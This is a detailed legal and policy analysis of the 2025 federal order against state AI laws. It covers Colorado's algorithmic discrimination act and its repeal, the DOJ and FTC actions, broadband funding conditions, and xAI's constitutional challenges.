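### Colorado's act and "woke AI"

The reason Colorado's act stayed in the order is much clearer, because the act combined two things Trump had already attacked. In April 2025, he signed an order, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. He told agencies to give low priority to enforcing it and told the attorney general to find out whether federal law preempted state laws that imposed it. Eight months before the AI order, the administration was therefore already looking for ways to defeat laws like Colorado's.

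The July order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" told agencies to buy only language models that met two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It treated DEI as the leading example of an ideology that distorts what models say. The order did not regulate the states, but in November Trump complained that states were trying to put DEI ideology into AI models and producing "Woke AI", according to ASIS International's *Trump Signs AI EO*. The law firm Goodwin (2025) reads the December order's passage on Colorado as part of the same campaign.

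The December order combined the two ideas by treating a rule against disparate impact as a cause of false output. Suppose a hiring tool scores older applicants lower because it learned from the careers of a young workforce, and its developer adjusts the tool to narrow the gap. On the administration's theory, the adjustment replaces truthful scores with false ones, and the state is responsible for that change.

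This description doesn't fit hiring tools well. A hiring tool's score predicts how well someone will do a job, and if the tool marks people down merely for having long careers, correcting it could make the prediction more accurate. In harder cases, a developer could narrow a gap between groups only by giving up some accuracy. Colorado's act did not require developers to alter any particular output, though a company that found an unlawful disparity might have had little choice but to change its tool's outputs. The order also leaves out the word "unlawful" when it quotes the act's definition of discrimination.

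When the draft order leaked, Alexei Klestoff, a lawyer at ZwillGen, said in Duball's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* that the draft accused state laws of requiring falsehood and deception but barely explained how. The signed order did not explain it either.

### The litigation task force

Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws. Pam Bondi, then attorney general, announced it in an internal memo on January 9, 2026, a day before the deadline. Its members came from her deputies' offices, the Civil Division and the Solicitor General's office. It was to consult Sacks and others about which laws to challenge, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*.

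The first legal ground the order suggests is that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts have inferred that states may not obstruct that commerce even where Congress has not acted, a rule lawyers call the dormant Commerce Clause. Transformer noted that the draft order's wording closely resembled an argument the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had published in September 2025.

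The firm's argument relied on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which the Supreme Court said that a state law is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The firm said that proposals such as New York's RAISE Act were unlikely to make anyone much safer, so their benefits were small. Bullock replies that this is a policy disagreement with New York's legislature, and that a court is unlikely to settle it in the firm's favor. The law in *Pike* required growers to pack Arizona cantaloupes in Arizona, and the Court distinguished it from safety legislation. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Court mostly confined the doctrine to laws that favor a state's own businesses over outsiders, and California's SB 53 treats in-state and out-of-state developers alike.

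The commerce argument applies to catastrophe laws at least as naturally as to Colorado's act, so the task force could have used it against SB 53 on its first day. But in their legal analyses of the order, Gibson Dunn thought Justice Department challenges were unlikely to succeed, and Bullock expected "slim pickings". He reasoned that any company with a good case against a state AI law could already have sued, and he knew of no such suit against the best-known laws.

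The Justice Department has taken part in few court cases over state AI laws. It joined a lawsuit against Colorado's act. In August 2026 it filed a statement supporting Elon Musk's company xAI in its challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). It does not appear to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

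Todd Blanche, Bondi's successor, merged the task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force in a memo of October 13, 2026. The new body took over its staff and open cases, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. It can still sue states because its duties include the department's civil litigation on AI. But most of its duties concern criminals, fraud and foreign governments, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. One of its leaders, Stephen Weiss, described department goals similar to those of SB 53: strengthening routine reporting on AI's risks and pressing companies to keep internal safeguards.

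By then the administration had itself intervened to slow the release of some advanced models. Krishnan told *Law, disrupted* that a new Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities had surprised the government in the spring of 2026, and that officials wanted time to protect power plants and other critical systems. Calling catastrophic risk "purely speculative" would have been awkward after that. These events weren't known when the White House edited the draft, so they can't explain the original cut.

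### Truthful outputs and compelled disclosure

The Commerce Department had until March 11, 2026, to publish its evaluation of state AI laws. The order specifies two kinds of law that the department must identify:

- laws that "require AI models to alter their truthful outputs";
- laws that may compel developers or deployers to disclose or report information in a way that would violate the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution.

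The first of these repeats the complaint about Colorado's law in more general terms. It does not fit SB 53, which regulates what companies publish about their risks rather than the answers their models give. The second does fit SB 53, which consists largely of duties to publish frameworks and report incidents. It also fits Colorado's act, which required impact assessments, documentation and notices to consumers, so that act was exposed on both counts.

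The reference to the Constitution limits the second category considerably. Governments lawfully require companies to disclose many things, such as food ingredients and public companies' finances, and a state would argue that safety reports are no different. But the two categories are only a minimum, and Commerce can list any law it considers onerous and in conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, even if the law is constitutional.

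No list had appeared by September 2026, six months after the deadline, and there was no sign of one by early December. The delay also held up the FCC, whose chairman was supposed to start considering a national disclosure standard within 90 days of the list's publication. The country still had no such standard in early December.

The FCC clause is the best evidence that the White House had not decided to spare catastrophe laws. Bullock thought it was presumably meant for SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and the signed order kept the draft's wording of the clause while dropping its criticism of SB 53. Some people who want preemption doubt the commission's authority, including Lawrence Spiwak, a firm supporter, who concluded that using the communications statute for this purpose would be a "Quixotic exercise in futility". Bullock suggests that the clause may have been meant to produce a standard for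 Congress to enact, which would avoid the question of the commission's authority but require a new law.

Another clause fit Colorado's law better. It gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, until March 11 to explain when that ban preempts state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". The reasoning is that a company deceives its customers if it alters a truthful answer to satisfy a state. The commission missed the deadline. In July, a federal proposal that was apparently the FTC's statement singled out Colorado's act, as Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. Colorado had repealed the act by then. A policy statement cannot normally preempt a state law, though companies and federal lawyers can cite one in court.

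### What the proposed federal law would spare

Trump also told Sacks and the president's assistant for science and technology to write a proposal for a national AI law that would preempt conflicting state laws. Only this part of the order could lead to full preemption, which requires an act of Congress. Trump set no deadline for the proposal, and the White House published a legislative framework in March 2026.

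The order instructs the two officials not to propose preempting lawful state rules on child safety, on computing and data center infrastructure (except general permitting reforms), or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. A fourth exemption covers "other topics as shall be determined". The list mentions neither catastrophic risk nor discrimination. The order gave readers at the time no reason to think SB 53 was safer than Colorado's act from a future federal law, except that Trump had not complained about SB 53 by name.

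The exemptions make sense after the moratorium's defeat in July. Parents and children's groups had been among its most effective opponents, and the child safety exemption gave them less reason to fight a federal bill. The order also calls for a national framework in which "copyrights are respected", which might appeal to musicians, but it does not exempt state laws on voice cloning such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act. Krishnan later described the administration's priorities as creators, communities, children and censorship. By censorship he meant removing bias from models, which, as this administration uses the term, is closer to an argument against discrimination laws than for them.

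The exemptions apply only to the proposed legislation, not to the lawsuits, the Commerce list or the conditions on federal money. Hendrix reported that Sacks promised at the signing not to push back on laws about children's safety, but the order does not make that promise binding on the administration. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, noted that the administration could try to use the order against most of California's AI laws, including the state's safeguards against catastrophic harm.

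### The broadband condition

The order puts at risk only the BEAD program money that states have left after paying to build networks. States had planned to spend these "non-deployment" funds on things like helping people get online, but in June 2025 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs the program, withdrew its approval for those uses. NTIA also made states cut their construction costs, which increased the amount left over to about $21 billion. Under the order, a state with an "onerous" AI law is ineligible for its share "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

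A state could lose only part of its broadband allocation, because the order does not cut off construction money. The Markup (2025) reported that California had a potential $1.8 billion at stake, but the state had already committed much of that to specific building projects.

NTIA was supposed to publish the conditions by March 11, 2026, but has repeatedly delayed them. In April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators to expect a plan "over the next two months" (Broadband Breakfast's *Lutnick Aiming for Non-Deployment Guidance ‘Over the Next Two Months’*, 2026). On June 30, NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, promised guidance "this summer" (Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). A notice published on September 3 covered only a new round of construction, and NTIA had yet to name the ineligible states (Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used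 on New Bidding Round*, 2026). The next day, NTIA said that further guidance was not coming right away (Neenan, 2026).

At the end of September, a bipartisan group of six senators was still asking for it. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) gives the example of New Hampshire, which had nearly $200 million waiting. So the delay has kept the money from every state, whatever its AI laws, and there was no sign that the delay had ended by early December.

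When the conditions appear, states will probably challenge them in court. They could cite a November 2025 ruling in which a federal court in Rhode Island struck down Department of Transportation grant conditions that required states to help enforce immigration law. Bullock reports that the court found the department had exceeded its powers under the grant statutes, acted arbitrarily, and violated the constitutional limits on federal spending conditions. States could make all three arguments about BEAD. But suing is hard until the list exists, so the delay has probably also protected the policy from legal challenge.

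The order also told agencies to consider similar conditions on their other discretionary grants. A state that already had an offending law could then get the money only by agreeing not to enforce that law during the grant period. These grants could give the federal government much more leverage than BEAD does, since by Bullock's figures more than a quarter of the roughly $1 trillion a year in federal grants to state and local governments is discretionary. But each program has its own statute, and some statutes would leave far less room than others for a condition about AI.

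### Bills that states dropped or delayed

Missouri is the clearest example of the broadband threat affecting debate on a state bill. The state planned to spend $800 million of its $1.7 billion BEAD allocation on construction, which left $900 million at risk. In the spring of 2026, Joe Nicola, a Republican state senator, sponsored a bill to ensure that a person or company would always be liable for harm caused by an AI model. Colleagues told him during debate that it could cost the state the $900 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI BIll Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026), which drew on reporting by the Missouri Independent. Representative Louis Riggs said it "will literally cost us" that sum. Nicola said he would ask the White House for its views to try to ease the opposition.

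Riggs was more certain than he had reason to be, because NTIA had not said which laws it would count as onerous. Its chief of staff, Brooke Donilon, had said in March that the agency would target only a "handful" of laws that directly affect "the development and success of AI". That description might cover Nicola's bill, and it would give officials an excuse to list SB 53. Some Missouri legislators may have disliked a broad liability bill for other reasons and used the $900 million as a convenient objection. Still, they cited a specific sum in open debate, which is about as direct as evidence of deterrence usually gets.

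In Louisiana, representatives said they had pulled or stopped work on four AI bills after the office of Governor Jeff Landry, a Republican, told them the White House opposed the bills. Broadband Breakfast links this to the state's broadband money but gives no figure. The legislators may have been responding to the money, or to a governor and a president of their own party. The White House also lobbied directly against a Utah bill on the risks of frontier models, so it could discourage a bill without a list of onerous laws.

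The vagueness of the threat probably made it more effective. With a published list of five laws, Missouri would have known that its money was safe, or at least what to avoid. Without one, a cautious legislator had to treat almost any AI bill as a risk. At the April hearing, Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked Lutnick whether the standard was not to legislate on AI at all. Lutnick answered that everyone should work together on "best practices", which would not have helped a state legislator decide how to vote.

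Missouri and Louisiana both fit Bullock's prediction that the threat would work best in conservative states that need the money. California fits it less well. It kept SB 53, but its legislators dropped a bill to cap broadband prices for low-income households after NTIA warned that the bill could endanger the state's BEAD funding. That bill had nothing to do with AI, and abandoning a proposal is easier than repealing a law, but evidently even California will sometimes give something up for broadband money.

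## Are discrimination laws unlawful, as the administration argues?

No court has decided whether Colorado's discrimination act was lawful. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in April 2026 and the Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later, but within days the parties agreed to pause the case, and Colorado then repealed the act. Opponents can still use the same arguments against other state discrimination laws, and the FTC added another in July. Most of these arguments look weak. The most serious is that the act pushed companies to make decisions based on race and sex, but that is largely an objection to disparate-impact law in general, which has been part of federal employment law since 1971.

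### xAI's complaint

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on April 9. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes AI systems as "promising instruments of enlightenment and free expression". The company made four constitutional claims, which a law firm summarizes in Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026). They concern free speech, interstate commerce, vagueness and equal protection.

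The free speech claim rests on the idea that building a model is a form of expression, because developers choose what it learns from and how it answers. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about which posts to display as protected expression. xAI argues that avoiding "algorithmic discrimination" would mean "redesigning, retraining, or constraining the Grok model" until its answers fit Colorado's idea of fairness. If so, the state was compelling speech on a contested subject, which it can almost never do. According to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, xAI also relies on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Court ruled that Colorado could not make a web designer create sites for same-sex weddings. xAI separately objects to having to disclose how it reduces bias.

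Three digital rights groups that criticize the administration, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), agree in a joint comment to the FTC that the First Amendment protects developers' design choices and the resulting outputs. But this does little to help xAI's case, because Colorado's act applied only to systems that made consequential decisions or were a substantial factor in them. It applied when a landlord had Grok rank apartment applicants and chose from the top of the list, but not when a student asked Grok about the causes of the Civil War. Turning people away because of their race is not protected speech merely because a language model produced the ranking. A state can likewise make an employer take down a sign reading "White applicants only," even though the sign contains only words. The ACLU (2026) similarly distinguishes uses of AI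 that count as speech or editorial activity from those that don't.

xAI has a better point about general-purpose models. If the company retrained Grok to make it safer for screening tenants, the change might also affect what Grok tells everyone else, so a rule about decisions could alter speech indirectly. The company could often avoid this by adjusting only the version it sells for screening. A court would have needed evidence about how such products work, and the case never got that far.

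The commerce claim is that Colorado was regulating business in other states. xAI is organized in Nevada, has its headquarters in Palo Alto and has no office in Colorado. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports the company's argument that the act applied whenever an AI system affected a Colorado resident, wherever the interaction took place. The act might have covered a Denver resident who applied for a job in Texas, which a judge could reasonably have found troubling. xAI added that retraining a model nationwide would be a "clearly excessive" burden under the *Pike* test.

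The Supreme Court's 2023 pork decision makes both versions of this claim difficult. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, and farmers in other states raised nearly all the pigs. The Court still upheld the dismissal of a challenge to the ban, and refused to treat a state law as invalid just because it changes how companies operate elsewhere. At most, xAI might have won an exception for decisions with little connection to Colorado.

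xAI complained that the act was too vague for companies to tell what "high-risk", "reasonable care" or "algorithmic discrimination" meant. Courts apply "reasonable care" in negligence cases every day, and Colorado's act listed the steps that would create a presumption that a company had taken it. The complaint about "high-risk" is stronger, because Colorado's own Judicial Department and legislative staff had disagreed about how much the act covered. But courts tolerate a good deal of uncertainty in business regulation with civil penalties, and Weiser was preparing rules that could have settled some of it.

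### The Justice Department's equal protection case

xAI's fourth claim was about equal protection, and the Justice Department made that its whole case when it intervened on April 24. It relied on a section of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that allows the department to join private suits over the denial of equal protection, which may explain why it left the other claims alone. Even so, commerce was the first legal ground that Trump's December order had suggested. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, point out that the department's complaint does not mention effects on other states.

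The Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause restricts states rather than private companies. The department therefore had to show that Colorado was making companies discriminate. Its argument has four steps:

1. The act made companies liable for disparate impact on the basis of "statistics alone".
2. To avoid liability, a company had to adjust its system until the gaps between groups narrowed, which meant taking race and sex into account.
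3. Jobs and college places are limited, so when one group's share rises, people in another group lose places because of their race or sex.
4. A state that requires this is violating the Constitution.

The statute's wording contradicts the first step. The act defined algorithmic discrimination to cover only "unlawful" treatment or impact, although Trump's order left that word out. Under federal employment law, a gap in outcomes is not unlawful by itself. An employer can defend the practice that caused the gap by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. A rejected applicant can then win only by identifying another practice that would have served the employer as well with a smaller gap, and that the employer refused to adopt.

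The definition also undermines the third step, because it covered unlawful "treatment" as well as impact. An employer that closed a gap by lowering men's scores would have violated Colorado's act by discriminating against men, so the act could hardly have required employers to do this.

This is a good answer to the claim that the act *required* discrimination. It is a weaker answer to the milder claim that the act encouraged discrimination, because the duty was to take care against foreseeable *risks*. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* shows that the department emphasized the word "risks". An employer can't know in advance whether a court will accept its reasons for a gap, so a nervous employer might try to remove every gap it finds, lawful or not. The word "unlawful" also doesn't specify which law a company should consult, and the rules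 on disparate impact differ between employment, housing, lending and education.

A larger limitation is that the word changes what is in dispute but does not settle it. If Colorado's act only repeated the existing standard for disparate impact, then a ruling that the act compelled discrimination would threaten the existing standard too. The administration might welcome that, given its general policy against disparate-impact liability.

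The Supreme Court has not decided whether disparate-impact law is consistent with equal protection, though Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) that it would eventually have to. In that case, New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few Black candidates scored high enough. The Court ruled that this was itself racial discrimination under federal employment law, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. In 2015, the Court allowed disparate-impact claims in housing by 5 to 4, but warned that a statistical gap alone is not enough to prove one. The present Court is more skeptical of policies that take account of race, so the department's theory is a reasonable prediction of where the law may go, but it does not describe current law.

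Even a complete victory for the department would have left part of Colorado's act standing. The Constitution lets states treat people differently by age and disability fairly freely, so the department's theory is weak against rules that protect older or disabled applicants.

### The diversity exemption

The department's other count concerns the act's exemption for AI used solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers, which the Justice Department (2026) called a carveout for "discriminatory algorithms". xAI's equal protection claim concerns the same clause. The argument is that a state needs a very strong justification to permit discrimination in favor of some groups while prohibiting it against others.

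Colorado could have answered that widening an applicant pool is different from choosing people from it. An engineering firm that uses AI to find more women to invite to apply has not rejected any men, and a hospital could use the same exemption to find more male nurses. The exemption also removed liability only under Colorado's act, so a man could still sue under federal law if the firm then favored women in hiring.

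This count still looks stronger than the one about compelled discrimination. The phrase "redress historical discrimination" is hard to read as neutral between groups, and the Supreme Court has repeatedly rejected general historical discrimination as a reason for racial preferences. A customer pool may raise harder questions than an applicant pool, because a lender might widen its pool by offering some people better terms. But winning on this count would have achieved little, because a court could have struck out the exemption and left the duties of care, impact assessments and notices in place.

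No judge considered either count. On April 27, the court granted a joint request to pause the case and suspend enforcement. Because the state joined the request, the pause is not evidence of who would have won. xAI had to file either a motion for an injunction or an amended complaint within 28 days of Colorado adopting rules or a replacement law, HR Dive reported. Colorado adopted the replacement law in May, and the case was still open on June 1, according to the case summary *xAI v. Weiser* (Gibson, 2026).

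### A hiring tool with a gap

A simple example shows what "reasonable care" might have involved. One hundred men and one hundred women apply for a job, and an AI tool selects 50 of the men and 30 of the women for interviews. The women's selection rate is 0.6 times the men's. Under the four-fifths guideline, a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of a disparate impact. To reach 0.8, the tool would have to select 40 women. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as 50 to 30 only about four times in a thousand, so the employer has good reason to look for a cause.

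The employer finds that the tool deducts points for gaps in a résumé, and that more of the women had taken time off to raise children. It checks its past hires and finds that people with gaps did the job just as well. It removes the deduction and keeps the same passing score, and the tool now selects 52 men and 44 women, a ratio of about 0.85. The change also helps a few men, and the tool never used anyone's sex as an input.

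With only 80 interview slots, the same correction would select about 43 men and 37 women, seven fewer men than before. This is the zero-sum situation the Justice Department describes. But those seven men would lose their places because the old tool had overrated them compared with applicants who had taken time off, and a woman with an unbroken résumé could lose hers for the same reason.

Now suppose the job is loading trucks by hand, and the tool relies on a lifting test that predicts performance well. The employer looks for an alternative and finds none that works. The gap remains, but the employer has a good argument that the gap is lawful, so reasonable care would probably have meant keeping a record of the investigation and leaving the results unchanged.

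The department's theory would apply if the employer took a cruder approach and added points to every woman's score until the ratio reached 0.8. That is intentional discrimination by sex, and Congress banned such adjustments to employment tests in 1991, so Colorado's act would have treated it as unlawful too.

The difficult case in between is a developer who trains several versions of a tool that are about equally accurate, then picks the one with the smallest gap between men and women. That version applies the same rule to every applicant, but the developer chose the rule with sex in mind. *Ricci* offers some support for this, because the Court said employers may consider, before giving a test, how to make it fair to everyone. A more skeptical Court could see the choice itself as discrimination. If the department's theory succeeds, it will probably affect this practice most.

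### Does changing the tool falsify a "truthful output"?

Whether the administration's complaint about false results makes sense depends on what the system is producing.

A hiring tool may make a *prediction*, such as a 60 percent chance that an applicant will stay for two years, and later events can show whether such predictions are accurate. Removing the résumé deduction made the tool's predictions better. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), writing for 21 state attorneys general, describes the same problem in medicine, where a genetics tool was less accurate for patients who were not white because its training data, though large, was racially uniform. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* also disputes the idea that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. It is right in many cases,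 but removing the lifting test to close the gap would make the predictions worse. That is also when an employer can best defend the gap as necessary.

A decision is neither true nor false. Inviting everyone who scores above a cutoff is a policy, whether the cutoff is 60 or 55. The attorneys general mention iTutorGroup, a company that paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle federal charges that its software automatically rejected applicants above a certain age. Deleting such a rule would not suppress the truth about older applicants.

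Most of the administration's complaints about "woke AI" are about chatbots' factual statements, which can be false. If a developer trained a model to misreport history, its output would be false in the ordinary sense. But Colorado's act did not regulate what chatbots said about history. The three digital rights groups make a related distinction in their joint comment. They consider the idea of accuracy clear for a system that diagnoses disease, less clear for one that evaluates job applications, and incoherent for the behavior of a language model as a whole.

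### The FTC's deception theory

On July 1, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to propose a policy statement on what it calls the suppression of accuracy in AI systems, as Trump's December order had required. The statement would apply Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", to how companies design their models.

Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sets out the reasoning. AI companies tell customers, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems try to give the most accurate output they can, and customers reasonably believe this. A company therefore deceives customers if it secretly steers its system toward another goal, for example by training it to correct "historical injustices" when it answers a factual question. Ordinary errors are not deception, because the company did not intend them. A company may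 pursue other goals if it discloses them prominently and persistently, but a line buried in the terms of service would not be enough.

The commission argues that complying with a state law is no defense to deception, and that federal law implicitly preempts a state law that requires a company to deceive its customers. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) named Colorado's act as a law that "appears to coerce" companies into altering their models' output.

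By then, Colorado had replaced the act, and the commission's statement discusses both versions. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) quotes a footnote in which the commission acknowledges that Colorado "materially revised" the law but maintains that the new version "poses many of the same concerns". According to Arnold & Porter, the commission is particularly worried that under the new law a developer could be liable when customers use its product to discriminate. The digital rights groups reply that this liability arises only in suits under existing discrimination law, and only for uses that the developer intended, advertised, contracted for or otherwise supported.

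Kevin Moriarty, who advised the FTC's previous chair, Lina Khan, argues in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) that the statement is less radical than it sounds. The commission's legal analysis covers only claims about a model, not claims made by it, so a company may build a chatbot with whatever politics it likes, provided it does not mislead people about having done so. To turn this into a broad rule, the commission has to assume that nearly every AI company implicitly promises that its model is free of ideology. Moriarty notes that in *International Harvester*, a case about tractors that could spray hot fuel, the commission declined to treat a company's silence about a hazard as deception because deception would then have almost no limits.

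The preemption argument also fails because companies can disclose what they changed. Suppose a company sells the corrected hiring tool and tells employers, "We tested this product for unlawful bias and changed how it scores résumés." It has obeyed Colorado's law and deceived nobody. Because a company can comply with both laws, preemption based on impossibility does not apply.

The commission could still argue that state law is an obstacle to what Congress wanted. Arnold & Porter suggest it could say that Colorado's law makes hidden distortion more likely by pressing developers to alter outputs in ways that are hard to disclose fully. This argument seems weak. The commission relies on *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline* (1988), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Michigan law on the finances of gas pipelines. The digital rights groups point out that Congress had given federal regulators comprehensive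 control over interstate gas. Section 5, by contrast, is a general ban on cheating customers, and states have enforced similar bans alongside it for decades. According to Moriarty, Andrew Ferguson, the commission's chairman, called this kind of preemption "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general.

A policy statement also lacks the force of law, and the digital rights groups cite a close precedent. The FCC adopted a policy statement on internet freedom in 2005, and in 2008 it tried to enforce those principles against Comcast for interfering with file sharing. A federal appeals court threw out the FCC's order in 2010 because the agency had not tied the order to any duty Congress had given it.

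EPIC (2026), a privacy group, draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that a reasonable consumer expects companies to obey the law, including civil rights law, so a tool that discriminates is more likely to violate that expectation than one adjusted to comply. It adds that discrimination may itself be an "unfair" practice under Section 5. The FTC took a similar view in its case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, finding that the company's facial recognition system had especially harmed Black, Asian, Latino and women customers. EPIC also cites a poll, published by a civil rights coalition, in which 75 percent of people wanted companies to prove that AI used for jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate. What people want from the law is not quite the same as what they expect from a product, but the commission's statement cites no survey of consumers' expectations, as the digital rights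 groups observe.

Some free-market groups that share the commission's dislike of state AI laws also object. R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) agrees that a patchwork of rules threatens interstate commerce, but warns that the commission is opening a "Pandora's Box" by policing the politics of algorithms. R Street would prefer that Congress write a national framework. The libertarian Cato Institute accuses the commission of making itself an arbiter of truth.

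These objections also show that the commission's position conflicts with xAI's. If a model's answers are protected expression, as xAI argued in court in Colorado, then a federal agency has no more right than a state to correct their slant. The Justice Department avoided this problem by not adopting xAI's free speech claim.

The public comment period for the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) ended on July 31, and the Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August. If the commission adopts it, companies may become more reluctant to correct bias in their products, even though no state law has been preempted, because an FTC investigation is expensive whether or not the theory behind it is sound.

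### California's training-data law

xAI has also sued California, over a law with a different purpose. Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish information about the data they used to train their systems. It does not tell them what data to use or what their models may say. xAI filed suit in late December 2025, more than three months before the Colorado case, and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would suspend the law while the case continued.

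A federal judge refused in early March. According to Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta* (2025), the judge found that xAI had not shown the law would affect its trade secrets. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The Knight Institute, a free speech center at Columbia University, filed a brief there in July arguing for greater transparency about AI systems, according to its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). The appeal was still pending in July.

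The refusal does not settle whether the law is constitutional, because a company can fail to get an early injunction and still win at trial. But this is the only one of the two xAI cases in which a judge has ruled on a request to block the law, and the state won that ruling. In Colorado, xAI obtained a suspension because the state agreed to one.

### Could the same arguments reach catastrophe laws?

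The equal protection argument cannot be used against catastrophe laws. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not require companies to compare outcomes between groups, and neither has a diversity exemption. The Justice Department chose this argument in Colorado, and it is the only theory in the suit with that limitation.

The commerce argument can be made against these laws, but the pork decision poses the same difficulty. A vagueness claim would be harder to make against SB 53, because the statute defines its main terms largely by numbers. A company could still argue that phrases such as "foreseeable and material risk" are vague.

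The state attorneys general point out that AI companies train their models not to help people build weapons of mass destruction, even where the training data would allow a correct answer. Such a refusal is not the most accurate answer to the user's question, but it would probably pass the FTC's own test for deception, because few users would be surprised by it and companies announce these policies publicly. The FTC's deception theory is even weaker against SB 53, which requires companies to publish their safety practices and follow them, because a truthful report about risk does not deceive anyone.

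Catastrophe laws are most vulnerable where they compel disclosure. The digital rights groups explain that courts may review a disclosure rule leniently if it is part of a broader regulatory system or covers "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a product, but much more strictly if it is intertwined with protected expression. They cite Bahrad Sokhansanj and Mackenzie Arnold, who consider a law safer when it requires disclosure of facts, such as the sources of training data, than when it requires judgments, such as an assessment of possible bias.

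On that reasoning, Colorado's impact assessments were more vulnerable to challenge than California's training-data law, and SB 53 is only partly vulnerable. Some of what SB 53 requires developers to disclose is factual, such as a model's release date or an incident they must report to the state. But a published assessment of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon involves judgment, and a developer that considers such fears exaggerated could argue that California is forcing it to discuss them on the state's terms. The Ninth Circuit accepted a similar argument in 2024, when it sided with X Corp., Musk's social media company, against a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation.

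SB 53 is easier to defend than that law because it concerns physical dangers from a product and lets each company write its own framework. But xAI's appeal over training data is before the same court, and a broad ruling for xAI would threaten SB 53 more than any argument the Justice Department made in Colorado.

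## Why did Colorado repeal its law, and what happened to discrimination laws elsewhere?

Support for Colorado's act was weak from the day Governor Jared Polis signed it, long before xAI or the Justice Department went to court. Polis doubted it, businesses campaigned against it, and its sponsor spent two years trying to rewrite it. By March 2026, three weeks before xAI sued, a working group that included civil rights advocates had agreed to drop the duty of reasonable care and the impact assessments. Under the replacement, SB 26-189, people must be told when software helps decide something about them and can ask for human review, but no one has to check whether the software discriminates. Other states mostly rejected the Colorado model too, though Illinois and California applied their ordinary civil rights laws to AI.

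### Doubts at the signing

The House passed the act 41 to 22 on May 8, 2024, and the Senate accepted the House's changes 28 to 7 the same day, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Polis, a Democrat who had been an internet entrepreneur in the 1990s, signed it nine days later "with reservations". He warned of a "complex compliance regime" and a patchwork of state rules, as the Colorado business news site The Sum & Substance reported in *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024). He hoped the act would start a national debate, and he asked legislators to amend it if Congress did nothing.

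Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and the act's sponsor, had worked with a Connecticut senator, James Maroney, on identical bills for the two states so that Colorado would not go first alone. As Colorado's final votes approached, Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, announced he would veto his state's version. Polis's staff wanted Rodriguez to settle for a task force, but he continued with the bill.

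Colorado's isolation gave the industry a good argument against the law. Ruthie Barko of TechNet, a trade group, warned that the state could become an island of regulation that entrepreneurs would avoid. The Consumer Technology Association had asked Polis to reject the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). The attorney general's office worried instead that the act had too few guardrails.

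In June 2024, less than a month after the signing, Polis, Rodriguez and Attorney General Philip Weiser publicly promised to revise the act before it took effect. They wanted to narrow its definitions, lighten the burden on small companies that only used other firms' software, and replace advance disclosure with investigations after the fact. They made this promise seven months before Trump returned to office, and the eventual replacement followed much of their plan.

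### The August 2025 special session

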